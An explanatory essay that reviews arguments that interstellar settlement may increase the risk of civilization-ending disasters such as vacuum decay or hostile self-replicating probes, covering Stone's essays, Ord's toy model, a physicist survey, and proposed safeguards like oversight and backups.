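Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that spreading to other stars could make a civilization less safe. Having many settlements protects it from disasters confined to one planet, such as asteroid impacts, wars and plagues. But some disasters could spread from one settlement to all the others, and more settlements mean more places where one could start.

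Stone lists ten kinds of disaster, including vacuum decay and an attack by self-replicating probes that destroy any civilization they find. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, which may be the case. If a small region fell into a lower state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, with almost no warning.

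Tiny risks add up across many settlements. Suppose a civilization has 100,000 independent settlements, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting such a disaster. The chance for the whole civilization is 1 in 10,000 per year, so the chance of a disaster within 10,000 years is

1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 63%.

A single settlement with the same annual risk would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one in that time. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion years, each of the 100,000 settlements would need an annual risk below 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>.

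The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's essay, gives a simple model of the trade-off. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail, so the civilization ends only if all its planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest:

| Planets | Chance per century that the civilization ends |
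|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. The first few settlements make the civilization much safer, and after that each new one adds more danger than protection. Bostrom's argument from colonies therefore holds for the first few settlements, but may not hold when a civilization already has a very large number of them.

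### Does physics permit such disasters?

Nobody knows whether a civilization could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 physicists, and 20 answered. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that the vacuum could decay and, if it could, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the decay. Multiplying these averages gives about a 9% chance that technology could do so. But few of the physicists gave an answer close to the average on the second question, with 11 answering 0% and five answering 90% or more.

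Four of those who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger vacuum decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. This is good evidence that ordinary experiments are safe, but weaker evidence that deliberate attempts would fail. As Nielsen points out in a different context, natural processes produce arrangements of matter more or less at random and produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, while an engineer who understands the problem can search for one that works.

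The five at the other extreme reasoned that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. This reasoning ignores limits on materials, as does the Effective Altruism Forum's version of the completion conjecture. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Stone's essay, gives the example of a black hole of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms, far more than the roughly 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of matter in the observable universe.

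*Destroying the universe*, an online essay that reviews the physics, gives a higher estimate than the survey. It puts the chance that the vacuum could decay at about 90%, and the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately cause this at about 25%. It rates success as very unlikely using only the solar system's resources. These numbers are informed guesses, since they depend on physics far beyond any experiment.

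Hostile replicators are a more credible danger, because they need no unknown physics. Whether they could destroy a whole civilization depends on the balance between attack and defence. Stone originally expected attackers to win any war between star systems. Finnveden thinks defenders are more likely to win, partly because a distant attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a small target that can move. Suppose a space habitat one light year away keeps changing course unpredictably with an acceleration of only a millionth of Earth's gravity. The attacker sees where it was a year ago, and a laser beam takes another year to arrive. By then the habitat, unlike a planet, could be up to 20 million kilometres from where the attacker would expect it.

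In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone (2026) now also leans towards the defenders. He thinks a civilization could probably stop replicators unless they had time to multiply unnoticed in uninhabited space. His confidence that any of these disasters is real and could end a galactic civilization varies between 20% and 70% "depending on the day".

An advantage for defenders would also protect the worst settlements, as Aviel Parrack points out in the comments on the 2025 essay. If a settlement tortured its inhabitants, nobody could force it to stop.

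### Oversight, backups and escape

Several commenters think a civilization would deal with these dangers before it had many settlements. Finnveden expects superintelligent AI to arrive well before interstellar colonization, which would leave plenty of time to plan. Settlers could then travel with AI monitors that prevent them from starting a disaster. Stone worries that settlers might leave before such AI exists, though he accepts that faster ships could probably overtake them. Such an early departure now looks unlikely, because AI has already solved famous mathematical problems, while nobody has built a probe that can copy itself.

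Stone thinks good oversight would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers, know every route to disaster, see anyone who attempts one, and be able to stop them. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid. He admits that this comes close to describing God. But if the overseers had bad values and nobody could remove them, the civilization might survive only as a permanent tyranny, which is another kind of flawed realization.

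In his 2026 essay, Stone looks for less drastic options. He argues that disaster is inevitable only if a civilization's members are powerful, numerous and independent in their values and actions, so changing any one of these reduces the danger. Settlements could have too little energy to cause a disaster, or machines could collect resources at other stars without anyone living there. If advanced civilizations tend to agree about morality, or at least about not destroying everything, independence would matter less. Running the same AI everywhere might produce similar agreement, but every settlement would then share its mistakes.

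Backups require fewer resources. If every settlement stored copies of the others' minds and records, the survivors could restore whatever a local disaster destroyed. This would protect well against accidents and most wars, but not against a disaster that reached every copy.

Distance could protect some of the copies. Jelle Donders suggests in the comments that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would soon be out of one another's reach, so no disaster could destroy them all. But another commenter, Dan Keys, points out that two probes leaving in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move apart at only 94% of it, as measured from either probe, so a signal from one can still reach the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually separate them for good, but only after billions of years. *Destroying the universe* models the spread of vacuum decay and finds that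 the galaxies at the outer edge of colonization survive if colonization is fast enough, but that almost nothing survives if it is slower.

None of these measures would protect a civilization from outsiders it doesn't control. Bostrom notes that inventions made elsewhere have destroyed civilizations before, as when Europeans crossed the oceans and devastated the peoples of the Americas and Australia. A ceiling on technology would help, because a mature civilization might meet outsiders with more resources but not with much better technology. But the ceiling would help little if outsiders triggered a disaster that nobody could stop.

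### The same argument for inventions and disasters

The main argument for completion is that people who keep trying will eventually succeed. The hazard-rate formula behind it applies equally to disasters. If a possible disaster has a constant chance of happening each year, however small, it will almost certainly happen eventually. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for a cure for ageing therefore has reason to take it seriously for vacuum decay.

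The two cases differ because people work to obtain useful capabilities, which raises the hazard rate, and try to prevent disasters, which lowers it. A civilization could even go a billion years without using its power to destroy everything, but only if the chance of using it stayed extraordinarily low.

A falling risk can make permanent survival likely. If a civilization's total risk of disaster starts at 0.01% a year and halves every 500 years, the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 7%. But if the number of settlements doubles every 500 years while the risk from each one halves, the total risk stays constant and disaster is almost certain. Settlements can't keep doubling for long, though, because the speed of light limits how fast a civilization can expand. If the risk per settlement kept halving, it would eventually fall faster than the number of settlements rose.

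*Space settlement and the time of perils* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad doubts existential risk will fall sharply after the present dangerous period. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, civilization would last only another 10,000 years on average.

It is harder to explain why risk would keep falling in a mature civilization than in a young one, because a mature civilization has few better safeguards left to invent. It would have to reduce its risk further with the technology it already has, for example by adding more safeguards of the same kind. If each safeguard independently fails one time in ten, each additional one cuts the risk tenfold. But real safeguards are rarely independent, since one design flaw or one traitor may defeat several at once.

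Stone's calculation also treats the settlements' risks as independent, although they all depend on whether the disaster is possible at all. If there is a 90% chance that the disaster is physically impossible, and a 10% chance that each settlement has the one-in-a-billion annual risk, the chance of disaster within 10,000 years is 6.3%, not 63%, and it never rises above 10%. Michael St Jules makes a similar point in the comments with two coins, one fair and one two-headed. If you flip one of them many times and see only heads, you can become confident that it is the two-headed coin. Stone replies that a galactic civilization would need to distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that almost always does, and he doesn't see how it could.

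### What security would require

Technological maturity would bring lasting security only if at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that no possible technology can cause a disaster that spreads to every settlement faster than anyone can stop it. A mature civilization would then need only enough settlements and backups to survive everything else, and Bostrom's optimism would be well founded. This condition may hold, but it depends on physics, so people can't bring it about.

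The other is that such disasters are possible but the chance that anyone ever causes one is small. People have more influence over this. They would need safeguards in place before anyone had the dangerous capability, and those safeguards would have to cover every settlement and keep working for as long as one disaster could still reach them all.

That period is probably not infinite. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from one another, and no single disaster will be able to destroy a civilization spread over many groups. To keep the total risk below 1% until then, the civilization's annual risk would have to be about 1 in 10<sup>13</sup>. With 100,000 settlements, the annual risk from each would have to be about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. If a settlement without safeguards had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, it would need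 16 independent safeguards that each failed one time in ten.

It would be very hard to show that the risk was so low. Bostrom notes that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely low probability, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much larger than that probability. Ord adds that only the actual risk has to be that low. A civilization could therefore be secure without ever being certain of it.
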